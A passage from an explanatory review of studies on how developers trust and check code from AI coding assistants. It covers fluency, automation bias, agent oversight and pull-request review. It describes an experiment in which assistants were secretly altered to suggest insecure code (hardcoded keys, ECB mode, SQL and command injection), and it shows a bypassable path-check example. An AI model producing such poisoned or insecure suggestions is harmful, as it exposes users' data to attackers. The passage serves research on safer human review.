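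But only four of the 18 scored six points. One of them took four minutes to add bcrypt. Another freelancer called the job "a piece of cake" and spent ten minutes adding MD5, an outdated and very fast hash function, without a salt. Six freelancers did not hash at all. Three used encryption, which anyone with the key can undo, and three used Base64, which rewrites data in a different set of characters that anyone can decode. The reminder had led these freelancers to add protection, but they didn't know enough to do it properly.

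Because the groups were randomly assigned, comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much each explanation contributes. Without the instruction, 17 of 21 freelancers failed to hash the passwords in their first version, compared with eight of 21 with it. The lack of an instruction accounts for nine of the 17 failures, or about half. By the stricter standard of six points, it accounts for only three of 19. Not being asked largely explains why developers did nothing to protect the passwords, but a lack of knowledge better explains why those who tried often did it badly.

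An instruction can also lead people to acquire the knowledge, so the two are not fully separate. All 12 students who hashed passwords in the 2018 study had copied the code from websites. They needed a reason to look up the method more than they needed to remember it, and an AI assistant makes the search much shorter.

In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password task with AI assistants available. In an online experiment with 80 freelancers, security instructions still significantly improved the results, and telling people to use AI as well did not weaken the effect. The researchers also tested 21 students in a laboratory in 2023. Four of the five told both to use AI and to store passwords securely hashed them, compared with two of the five told only to use AI. None of the five given neither instruction hashed passwords, but this means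 little because they never got their programs to store any user data.

The screen recordings show why developers who use an assistant still need something to make them think about security. One student, who had been told to use AI but had been told nothing about security, asked ChatGPT about validating passwords. ChatGPT recommended several changes, including bcrypt. The student adopted all of them except bcrypt, and later said they had not been aware that security mattered.

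When something prompted a student to consider security, the assistant could make up for a lack of knowledge. One student, whom the researchers had told to store passwords securely, did not know what a salt was but copied ChatGPT's bcrypt code and scored six points. Another received a similar recommendation but could not install the library, so the student told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible and asked for another way to hash a password. ChatGPT suggested SHA-256, a fast hash function, without a salt. The student accepted this and scored two points. The student would have needed some knowledge of salts to recognise that the second answer was much weaker than the first.

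## How polished code and explanations raise trust

When a request leaves out security, the developer has only the finished code to judge. AI-written code usually reads well, with descriptive names, a conventional layout and often an explanation, but an assistant can produce all of this for insecure code too. A theory from psychology suggests that such polish makes people trust code too much, and experiments on code support parts of that theory. But tidy code is also easier to check, so polish could also help reviewers.

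### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is how easy something is to read and take in. Psychologists study it by presenting the same content in different ways, such as printing a statement in a clear or a faint typeface. In a 2009 review, Alter and Oppenheimer found that many different ways of making a statement easier to process tended to make it seem truer. The effect weakens when people notice an irrelevant cause, such as a printer low on toner, because they can attribute the difficulty to the printer instead of the text.

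In *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, Serra writes that learners in laboratory studies think they know material better when it seems easy to process, even when that ease does not predict their test results. Serra questions whether the effect matters outside the laboratory.

The evidence that ease raises trust is stronger than the evidence that it makes people think carelessly. The second claim matters most for code, because if difficulty generally made people think harder, awkward code would put reviewers on their guard and polished code would not. Alter and colleagues (2007) reported four experiments in which people relied less on mental shortcuts, or reasoned better, when the text was hard to read or when they were frowning. But Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled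 the best-known of these experiments with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read fonts had no effect on how many problems people solved.

### From tidy code to a missed flaw

The theory predicts that tidy names, familiar libraries and a confident explanation make suggested code easy to read, and that developers take this ease as evidence of quality, much as one Stanford participant trusted code because it used library functions. Developers would then stop looking for flaws sooner and accept code with flaws that a longer search would have found.

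*Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) claims that flaws in AI-written code can be hard to detect when the code is fluent, idiomatic and confident, but it does not test this. The claim is the last step in this chain, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence from code |
|---|---|
| Polish makes code easier to understand | good for names, poor for AI-written comments |
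| Readers take ease as a sign of quality | readable code earns somewhat more trust |
| Readers stop searching sooner | mostly inferred; results on reading time conflict |
| More flaws get through | no direct test; an experiment with untidy code points the other way |

Trusting tidy code can be perfectly reasonable. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a tidy function is secure are

odds before looking × P(tidy | secure) / P(tidy | insecure).

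Suppose 80% of a team's secure functions are tidy, compared with 40% of its insecure ones, because programmers who care about tidiness tend to care about security too. Tidiness then doubles the odds that a function is secure. If an AI assistant writes 95% of both kinds tidily, tidiness no longer helps distinguish secure code from insecure code. These figures are invented, but Veracode's tests found a similar pattern in code that had almost no syntax errors but often failed on security. Developers who learned from their colleagues' work to treat tidy code as more secure could therefore misjudge code from an assistant.

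### Readability, organisation and source

Before AI assistants were common, researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the University of Tulsa ran a series of experiments on why programmers trust code they did not write. Walter, Gamble and colleagues (2017) prepared 18 Java classes (self-contained units of code) for the experiments and made 16 of them worse in controlled ways. To reduce readability, they misused capital letters, indentation, braces and line breaks. To reduce organisation, they added confusing nesting, grouped methods badly and handled errors improperly. They also labelled each class as coming from a "reputable" or an "unknown" source.

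Alarcon and colleagues (2017) found that professional programmers rated code as more trustworthy when it was more readable or came from a reputable source. The code's organisation had no such simple effect. A second, online study largely reproduced the ratings but found no significant main effects on reading time. If readable code earned trust by leading programmers to stop examining it sooner, they should have spent less time reading it.

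*The Influence of Personality on Code Reuse* (Ryan, Walter and colleagues, 2019) used the same material to study the decision to reuse code, which is similar to accepting a suggestion. The 73 participants, who all had at least three years' programming experience, rated the trustworthiness of all 18 classes and chose "Use" or "Don't Use" for each. The two answers were correlated at 0.60, so trust and acceptance were related but not identical. The table gives the estimated share of classes that participants would use.

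| Feature | High or reputable | Medium | Low or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 90% | 85% | 84% |
| Organisation | 81% | 88% | 89% |
| Source | 90% | – | 83% |

Readability and a good source each added six or seven percentage points. Good organisation lowered the figure, contrary to the theory. Ryan and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on disorganised code, understood it better as a result, and found nothing wrong with it.

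A more mundane explanation is that the classes themselves differed. The experiment used 18 classes for 18 combinations of readability, organisation and source, so a single class appears to have represented each combination. The researchers left two classes in good condition. Of the 73 participants, 66 would have used the one labelled as coming from an unknown source, but only 56 would have used the one labelled reputable. This gap of 14 percentage points is in the opposite direction to what the labels would lead one to expect and is larger than any effect in the table, which shows how much differences between classes could matter. Alarcon's experiments used the same material, so their agreement with this one does not rule the problem out.

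All the code in these experiments was also free of errors and vulnerabilities, and Ryan's participants knew that it compiled. Participants were right to trust it, so the experiments can show that appearance affects trust but not that it makes people miss flaws.

### Labelling the same code as human or AI

Developers who know that code came from an AI assistant might discount its polish, and many reviewers believe they do. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries who had experience of AI-authored changes. Of these, 64.9% said they start with less trust in such a change than in a colleague's. If they still had doubts, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one.

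Experiments that change only whether code is labeled as written by a human or an AI have found smaller effects. In the largest, Singh and colleagues' *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision. The researchers varied the revision's correctness, the code's complexity, and whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether participants accepted correct revisions or rejected incorrect ones.

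Two smaller experiments did find effects. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Huang and colleagues, in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written. The machine was an automated repair tool that predates current AI models. In the other, by Tang and colleagues, 28 participants checked and repaired AI-written code. Those who knew its origin put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the developers in that study could not reliably recognise machine-written code on their own.

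The results may differ because the tasks did. Tang's participants had to repair the code, so they could act on their extra suspicion, whereas a reviewer who is asked only to accept or reject code can be suspicious without finding the flaw. People may also overstate their caution in surveys. Either way, labelling code as AI-written does little to protect people from being misled by polished suggestions, because the label is the same on secure and insecure ones.

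### Longer explanations and confidence

Assistants often explain their code, and the clearest evidence of how explanations affect users' confidence comes from a study of general-knowledge questions. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people in the United States for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each participant saw 40 questions with an AI model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

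In the main experiment, with 179 of these people, the researchers varied the explanations. Some gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", while others added a short or a long justification. For GPT-3.5, the three versions had median lengths of 9, 34 and 115 words. People were more confident in answers with a short justification than in those with none, and more confident still when the justification was long.

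Longer explanations raised participants' confidence without improving their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. To measure discrimination, the researchers compared each correct answer with each incorrect one and counted how often participants gave the correct one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no justification, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

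Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned sure and unsure wording regardless of whether the answer was right, so the wording could mislead. In a separate experiment, people who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, which is one reason for proposals to show users how uncertain a model is.

These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check an answer, and when they overruled the model they were right only 33% of the time. A developer can check code by reading it, running it or consulting the documentation. The result therefore applies best to developers who rely on the explanation because they do not understand the code, such as the student who copied a hashing function without knowing what a salt was.

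### Explanations of code

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on code in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line that stops a program with an error if a stated condition does not hold. Developers can use assertions to check AI-written code, but a wrong assertion gives false assurance. The researchers paired each of 26 short Python functions with one correct and one incorrect assertion, both written by an AI model. They asked 86 programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, to judge ten assertions each.

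The programmers approved 74% of the correct assertions, but also 51% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Its incorrect assertion compares the result with a list that keeps the duplicates. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion expects [1, 1] and fails. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion approved it.

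Each assertion came either with no comment or with one of four kinds: an exact description, one that left out a condition, one that added a condition, or one that did both. Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy, although Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help. Comments that left out a condition had the worst combination of results, with lower accuracy than no comment (54.3% compared with 62.7%) but higher average confidence (4.25 compared with 3.99). The rise in confidence is the stronger finding (p = 0.005). Accuracy with these comments was significantly lower than with exact comments (p = 0.037) but not significantly lower than with no comment, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

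The timings give mixed support to the idea that trust makes programmers stop looking for errors early. Programmers who wrongly approved a bad assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught it took 123. But the second group may have spent the extra time after finding the error, since people in a follow-up study often worked through an example to confirm an error they already suspected. Comments also slowed people down, from about 94 seconds without one to between 105 and 115 with one, so any harm from the incomplete comments did not come from making people hurry.

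An explanation can also give a reader something to disagree with. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people decided whether to accept changes to Python programs, with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers varied how much of GPT-4o's reasoning people saw.

| What participants saw | Trust (out of 5) | Agreed with the AI |
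|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Advice with reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Advice, reasons and notes on specific lines | 3.99 | 77% |

People trusted the fullest explanations most but followed them less often than the advice with reasons alone, although neither difference was significant after correction. Every written comment that disputed or doubted the AI's reasoning came from people who had seen the fullest version. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail leads people to scrutinize the advice. Scrutiny did not help in this experiment because the AI's advice always matched the project's actual decision, so every disagreement counted as a mistake. If some of the advice had been wrong, the same scrutiny might have helped people catch the errors.

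The two experiments with code suggest that explanations raise confidence more reliably than they improve judgment. Neither involved a vulnerability, and both used explanations from models that are now old.

### Readable code is easier to check

The main benefit of polish is that it helps reviewers understand code, which they have to do before they can notice what is wrong with it. *IDEAL* (2021), which presents a tool for checking names in code, cites an estimate that well-constructed names improve comprehension by 19%.

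Ryan and colleagues describe an older experiment on defect detection, in which Albayrak and Davenport (2010) gave programmers code with deliberately poor names and indentation. When both were bad, participants found fewer of the real defects and reported more defects that did not exist. The untidy code made people suspicious, as the fluency theory predicts, but they suspected the wrong lines. The real defects were functional errors, not vulnerabilities, so the result may not carry over fully to security.

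An experiment by Singh and colleagues also suggests that difficulty alone does not make reviewers more careful. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the surrounding code was complex. Untidy code is a different case, though, because it is hard to read due to how it looks rather than what it does.

Both effects can operate at once. Let a be the chance that a reviewer searches a flawed suggestion properly, and b the chance that a proper search finds the flaw. The catch rate is then

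c = a × b.

Polish may make reviewers less likely to check code carefully, because it looks trustworthy, but more likely to find a flaw when they do, because the code is easier to follow. Suppose reviewers carefully check untidy code 80% of the time and find a given flaw in 40% of those checks, so they catch 32% of flaws. If polish changes these rates to 60% and 60%, they catch more flaws (36%), but if it changes them to 50% and 60%, they catch fewer (30%).

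The balance probably depends on the flaw. Clean layout makes it easier to spot an SQL query built by joining strings. The profile function, however, let strangers edit each other's accounts because a check was missing. Tidy code makes it easier to see what a function does, but the reviewer still has to work out what it should do. For flaws of that kind, polish may lower a without raising b by much.

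### Testing the same flaw in polished and unpolished code

An experiment could separate the two effects by giving reviewers the same flaw in different wrapping. Here is the path check from the Stanford directory task in a polished version:

```python
def open_user_file(requested_path):
    if not requested_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(requested_path)
```

And here is an unpolished one:

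```python
def f(x):
  if x[:8]!="/safedir": return None
  return open( x )
```

The two behave identically, and in both an attacker can use ".." to escape from the directory. The polished name deliberately omits the word "safe", because reviewers might otherwise respond to a claim about security rather than to readability. For the same reason, researchers should vary explanations separately from names and layout.

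Each program would also need a repaired version in both styles. Without secure programs, a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. Each reviewer would see a given program only once, but every program would appear in all four versions across the full group of reviewers. This would avoid a weakness of the Java experiments, in which a difference between two classes could be mistaken for an effect of readability.

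One group would review the programs as they normally do and stop whenever they liked, which gives c. A second group would have to search every program for vulnerabilities for exactly ten minutes and mark the faulty line, which gives an estimate of b. Dividing c by b gives a, provided that people who choose to search do so about as well as people who are required to.

Suppose ordinary reviewers caught 30% of the flaws in polished code and 32% in unpolished code, while the searching group caught 60% and 40%. Then a would be 0.5 (30/60) for polished code and 0.8 (32/40) for unpolished code. Polish would have made flaws much easier to find but reviewers much less likely to look. These effects would nearly cancel, so the ordinary reviewers' results alone would suggest that polish makes no difference. Getting reviewers to search would help far more than making the code less tidy.

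The ordinary group would have to make nearly 400 independent judgments of flawed code in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 50%. If each person judged three flawed programs in each style, that would take about 130 reviewers, and somewhat more in practice because one person's answers tend to be similar.

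## Automation bias and flaws that give no visible sign

A suggestion's polish is one reason a reviewer might not check it properly. Another is that the code an AI assistant writes usually works. Psychologists have studied the same situation in cockpits and control rooms, where people tend to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence themselves, which is called automation bias. In programming, it should do the most harm when flaws give no visible sign, since no error message or failed test reveals the mistake. But "bias" may be an unfair word when developers skip checks that aren't worth the effort.

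### A simulated cockpit with an imperfect aid

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment from a research programme she ran with Kathleen Mosier and others. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map.

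Half of the students had an aid that displayed a prompt when an event needed a response. Of the 100 events, it prompted correctly for 88, gave no prompt for six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

An omission error is a failure to respond because the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Students made an average of 3.92 of these errors in six chances, although the instruments that contradicted the aid were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

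Even so, the aid improved the overall score. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The last figure in the third row comes from subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

A machine that followed every prompt would have scored 88, so the students' monitoring added less than one point to what the aid could have achieved alone.

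On average, participants guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they did not rely on it out of an inflated view of its accuracy. Those who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid let them hand over responsibility.

### Why a reliable aid gets less attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of people using automation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They connected automation bias with complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

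People have limited attention, and they give priority to work that visibly needs doing over checks that nearly always find nothing. A student in Skitka's experiment who checked the instruments after every prompt would have found that they agreed with the prompt about 15 times out of 16. Each agreement makes the next check seem less worthwhile. A regular AI user described the same process to researchers: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

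Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's second experiment suggests a partial exception. Students who had learned about both kinds of error made 2.59 commission errors in six chances, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but their omission errors did not change significantly.

All three ideas apply to programming. A developer makes a commission error by accepting a flawed suggestion despite available evidence against it, for example in the library's documentation. A developer makes an omission error by failing to notice a missing protection because the assistant neither wrote it nor mentioned it, as with the missing login check that let strangers edit each other's profiles. A complacent developer answers messages while an agent works and then reads only its summary.

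The students could get the right answer by glancing at a gauge, whereas developers can spend half an hour checking unfamiliar code for security and still miss the flaw. Developers therefore have a better excuse for not checking.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people supervise a coding agent. Their 36 participants were aged 19 to 35, and most rated their Python as intermediate. Each used the agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up a customer's charges. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They also had to run automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see.

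The researchers controlled what the agent produced so that each participant received two correct functions, two with a defect that made the checks fail, and two with a defect that the checks did not detect. They warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In one task, the function had to merge overlapping classes in a room's timetable. In outline, its silent defect was this:

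```python
if next_start <= current_end:
    merge(current, next_class)
```

The condition uses `<=` instead of `<`, so it merges a class that ends at 10:00 with one that starts at 10:00, even though they don't overlap. Only one of the 12 people who saw this defect repaired it. In the billing task, the function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 people repaired that defect.

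Across all six tasks, participants repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues say people readily identified the visible failures but give no rate for comparison. Participants could not finish a task until the checks passed, so they had little chance to overlook the visible failures.

Participants were almost as confident when they failed to repair a defect as when they succeeded. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to repair. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they repaired the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Their confidence therefore gave almost no indication of which functions needed another look.

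### What the participants checked

Few people accepted the code without checking it further. The researchers traced each defect that gave no visible sign through five stages, and most failures occurred at the second.

| Stage | Tasks (of 71) | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 | 92% |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
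| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Repaired it | 26 | 87% |

Participants repaired two more defects in other ways. In 23 tasks, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. These checks would not necessarily reveal the billing defect, and a test with a cancelled charge would miss it. A participant could find it by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the balance was not zero.

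In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realize what it meant. These cases most resemble the commission errors in the cockpit, because the contrary evidence was already on the screen.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairs, so the gap is not evidence that slowing people down would help. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when participants caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed one. Developers may therefore judge how well they have checked better than they judge the result.

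More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had scored. The repair rate then rose from 28% to 51%, while average confidence barely changed. Participants did not check more often in the second round, but they targeted their checks better. One participant suspected a trap after seeing the results, so part of the gain may come from learning that the study contained hidden defects. Developers get no such scores to reveal silent flaws in their own projects.

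A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This difference is fragile because the second group had only six people and the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The two counts add up to 13 repairs, but the reported overall rate for defects after a visible failure implies 14. If the missing repair belongs to the second group, a standard exact test gives p = 0.14 instead of 0.023.

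### From wrong results to insecure code

The defects in this experiment made programs give wrong results. None was a vulnerability, so the 39% is not a catch rate for security.

The reasons people missed the flaws in the experiment should also apply to security flaws. A path check that an attacker can bypass also passes ordinary tests, and rerunning the supplied example does not reveal the flaw. Knowing what to examine is probably even harder for security, because participants in the experiment could compare the code with a written list of requirements. Developers often leave security out of the request, so they have no such list and must work out for themselves what an attacker might do. A vulnerability may also go unnoticed until someone exploits it, whereas a wrong bill eventually leads to a complaint.

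Some vulnerabilities are easier to find than these defects. Developers can learn the pattern of SQL injection once and recognise it anywhere, whereas only someone who knows a timetable's rules can spot a wrong comparison in it. Even among six small tasks of similar length, the catch rate ranged from 8% to 75%, so the pattern of poorly aimed checks is more likely to carry over to security than any particular percentage.

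### Thirty professionals given insecure suggestions

An earlier experiment, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), tested security directly. It began with an online survey of 238 people, about 90% of them students, though most had been paid to program. About 51% said they always or often trusted code from completion tools, compared with 12% for tools that generate code from a written request. Most of the completion users named IntelliSense, which mainly lists available functions and parameters, so they were not judging whole functions written by an AI model. Only three respondents gave security as a reason for distrust.

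The researchers then recruited 30 professional developers, who had ten years' experience on average, from three companies. Ten used a completion tool, ten used a tool that generated code from a written request, and ten had neither. All could search the web. The researchers had altered both tools to suggest insecure code without telling the participants.

When asked to encrypt social security numbers, the tools suggested writing the key into the program, where anyone who reads the code can use it. They also suggested ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of text to identical output and so leaves patterns visible. For a database query, they suggested building the query by joining strings. For a third task, looking up an internet address by running a system command, they suggested code that let a visitor add their own commands.

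The table shows how many people submitted code with each flaw. The numbers in parentheses are the cases in which the flaw came from the tool.

| Flaw | Completion (of 10) | Written request (of 10) | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key written into the program | 8 (4) | 10 (9) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 3 (3) | 8 (8) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 8 (3) | 9 (9) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 5 (3) | 7 (7) | 2 of 10 |

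Developers who made written requests left 34 of 40 possible flaws in their code (85%), compared with 24 of 40 for completion users (60%) and 16 of 38 for those with no tool (42%). With ten developers per group, these percentages are rough, but the difference in encryption modes between the written-request and no-tool groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005). The insecure SQL suggestion did no measurable harm, because nine of ten developers wrote an injectable query without any help.

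### Why completion did less damage

Developers using the completion tool were not necessarily more alert than those using the request tool. Most began by searching the web. Some pasted a complete example, which left nothing for the tool to suggest. Others typed in code from a web page and ignored suggestions because they already knew what they wanted to write. Developers using the request tool mostly asked it first and built on its answer.

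The group without a tool also did better for reasons other than careful security checks. Four of its members found the same web page, which happened to have a random key and a sound encryption mode. Eight avoided command injection because they left the library's safe default setting unchanged. So the experiment partly compared a bad source of code with several good ones, much as the Stanford trial may have done.

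One user of the code-completion tool showed nearly pure automation bias. He had chosen a sound encryption mode, but an unrelated error stopped the program. While he was fixing the error, the tool suggested ECB, and he replaced his original choice with it. He also accepted the tool's fixed key after an error about key length, explaining that he "just used the code that the tool suggested".

The developers with the request tool mostly checked whether the output was right and then submitted the code. Four of the ten said they lacked confidence in their understanding of the code, yet all ten rated the address task "very easy". These developers could accept insecure code without being overconfident, because they could doubt their understanding and still see no reason to delay a program that worked.

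One developer, a security specialist, tried to protect the address task by rejecting input containing a vertical bar or a percent sign. Oh and colleagues counted the answer as secure. But on Linux a semicolon also starts a new command, and the published code lets it through. The true figure for command injection with the request tool is therefore probably eight of ten.

Security specialists did no better overall. The eight who had a tool accepted 20 of 32 possible flaws from it, compared with 26 of 48 for the other 12 developers. This comparison is rough because completion users who pasted code from the web never saw some of the suggestions.

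The experiment does not show how selective the developers were, because the tools never offered a secure version of the same code. Developers who accept nearly everything would have produced the same results as developers who miss security flaws in particular. The suggestions were also insecure far more often than a normal assistant's, so the final rates are weak evidence about ordinary work.

### Accepting code and keeping it

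Accepted suggestions are easy to count because the developer presses a key or clicks a button to accept each one. But developers can edit or delete accepted code before anyone uses the program, so a count of acceptances can overstate how much they rely on the assistant.

*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) discusses this kind of behaviour as part of how developers adjust their trust. It cites a survey of 410 developers in which even daily users initially accepted few suggestions. It also cites Sabouri and colleagues (2025), who found that trust in AI assistants changes with experience and context.

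Discarding code makes a program more secure only if developers discard flawed code more often than sound code. Suppose 40% of accepted suggestions are flawed and a developer later deletes half of them all at random. Of the remaining suggestions, 40% are still flawed. If the developer instead keeps 30% of the flawed suggestions and 63% of the sound ones, only 24% of the remaining suggestions are flawed. The developer keeps about half of the suggestions in both cases, so the share kept cannot show whether the developer is catching flaws.

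Developers usually edit or delete a suggestion because it doesn't work or doesn't fit. A flaw with no visible sign causes neither problem, so it doesn't prompt them to change the code. In the C programming trial by Sandoval and colleagues, many flaws remained after participants edited the suggestions.

### Human review of agents' pull requests

An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that people can inspect and discuss before merging it into the project. Public records show whether anyone reviewed a pull request, but not how closely.

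*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked pull requests from AI agents in public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for changes written by people. If automation always made people less careful as they got used to it, the share should have risen.

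Other measures are less reassuring. Projects merged agents' changes several times faster than people's and discussed them less, even per line of code. For 40.1% of agents' changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human changes had a similarly limited review. A developer who forgot to request a security check may also forget to look for it when reviewing the code.

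Agents' changes receive more independent review than human ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues note that either definition is defensible.

They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues that found the opposite trend within individual reviewers, who approved more of the agents' changes over time and commented less. Both findings could be right, since projects may have started assigning reviewers to more changes while each reviewer looked at them less closely. Reviewers may also have become less strict because the agents had improved.

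*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Duma and colleagues in which people who took part in reviews often steered the agent instead of independently checking its code. It also cites Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code needed more correction.

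Many practitioners believe that the volume of code is making reviews shallower. Agarwal and colleagues drew this claim, among others, from 3,100 blog posts and forum threads. It matches the finding that complacency appears when tasks compete for attention, but the posts are opinions, and the researchers treat the claim as a hypothesis to test.

None of these studies reports how often reviewers catch vulnerabilities in agents' changes. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to find changes that contained a vulnerability and count how many the reviewers stopped. This is hard to do with public records because they omit flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

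### Bias or sensible delegation

Nobody can check everything an assistant writes and still save much time. Let p be the probability that a suggestion is flawed, d the chance that a check would find the flaw, L the loss it would prevent, and k the cost of the check. A check is worthwhile when

p × d × L > k.

Suppose a check takes half an hour of a developer's time, worth $50, and finds 40% of flaws. If 1% of suggestions are flawed, as might be true of changes to a page's layout, the check is worth doing only if a flaw would cost more than $12,500. For security-sensitive code, where 57% of Claude Fable 5.1's working solutions on SusVibes had the flaw in question, that threshold falls to about $220. It is therefore sensible to accept the layout change unread, but not a login function.

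A sensible developer can still get p wrong, because people learn how reliable an assistant is from the failures they see, and they don't see silent flaws. A developer who judged Fable 5.1 only by whether its code worked would think it very reliable. A developer in a hurry also has less reason to check when much of the loss L would fall on customers whose data leaks, since all the time spent checking is the developer's own.

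Skitka's experiment is fairly strong evidence for a real bias. Students had accurate gauges in view and knew that the aid made mistakes, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. But they also had to keep the joystick on target, and looking at the gauges took attention away from that. She proposes a stricter test, in which people know exactly how reliable each source is for every decision and can see both equally easily. Under this test, anyone who still follows the automated source when it is less reliable is biased.

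The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is more ambiguous. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth much effort, which is what a sensible delegator would say. Participants' high confidence in solutions whose defects they missed is not conclusive either. If they repaired all the visible failures and left the correct functions alone, about 80% of their final solutions were right. Someone who knew this average but could not tell the tasks apart would have had reason to be fairly confident in every one. Delegation is a weaker explanation for the five cases in which people had already done the checking but overlooked the evidence it produced. They may have misread the output, as programmers also do with their own code.

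An experiment with developers could separate these explanations by varying the flaw rate, the stakes and the effort of checking, and telling participants all three. Developers who delegate sensibly would check more when flaws were common or serious, and would always use a reliable scanner report that took no effort to use. Biased developers would ignore some of those reports. Complacent developers would catch a smaller share of flaws after a long run of correct suggestions, even though they knew the flaw rate had not changed.

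To show that the bias is specific to automation, researchers would have to tell half the participants that the same code and track record came from a colleague. Singh and colleagues found that naming an AI as the author made no clear difference to what reviewers accepted, which is evidence against a special deference to machines. But their reviewers were not shown a history of good suggestions from the AI, and in the cockpit research, repeated success is what reduced attention.

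## Whether expert reviewers catch more flaws

If developers often accept insecure suggestions without checking them properly, a team could have experts check them instead. An expert may have many years of programming experience, security training, or knowledge of the particular weakness or library in the code. The evidence is strongest that knowing the particular weakness helps reviewers catch flaws. Years of programming seem to help only a little once a reviewer can read code fluently, and few security specialists have taken part in the experiments. Most of the evidence comes from people who reviewed human-written code or wrote code themselves.

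### Skill and readiness to object

A reviewer can catch more flaws by recognising them better or just by objecting more often. To tell which, researchers need to know both the share of flaws the reviewer catches and how often the reviewer objects to sound code.

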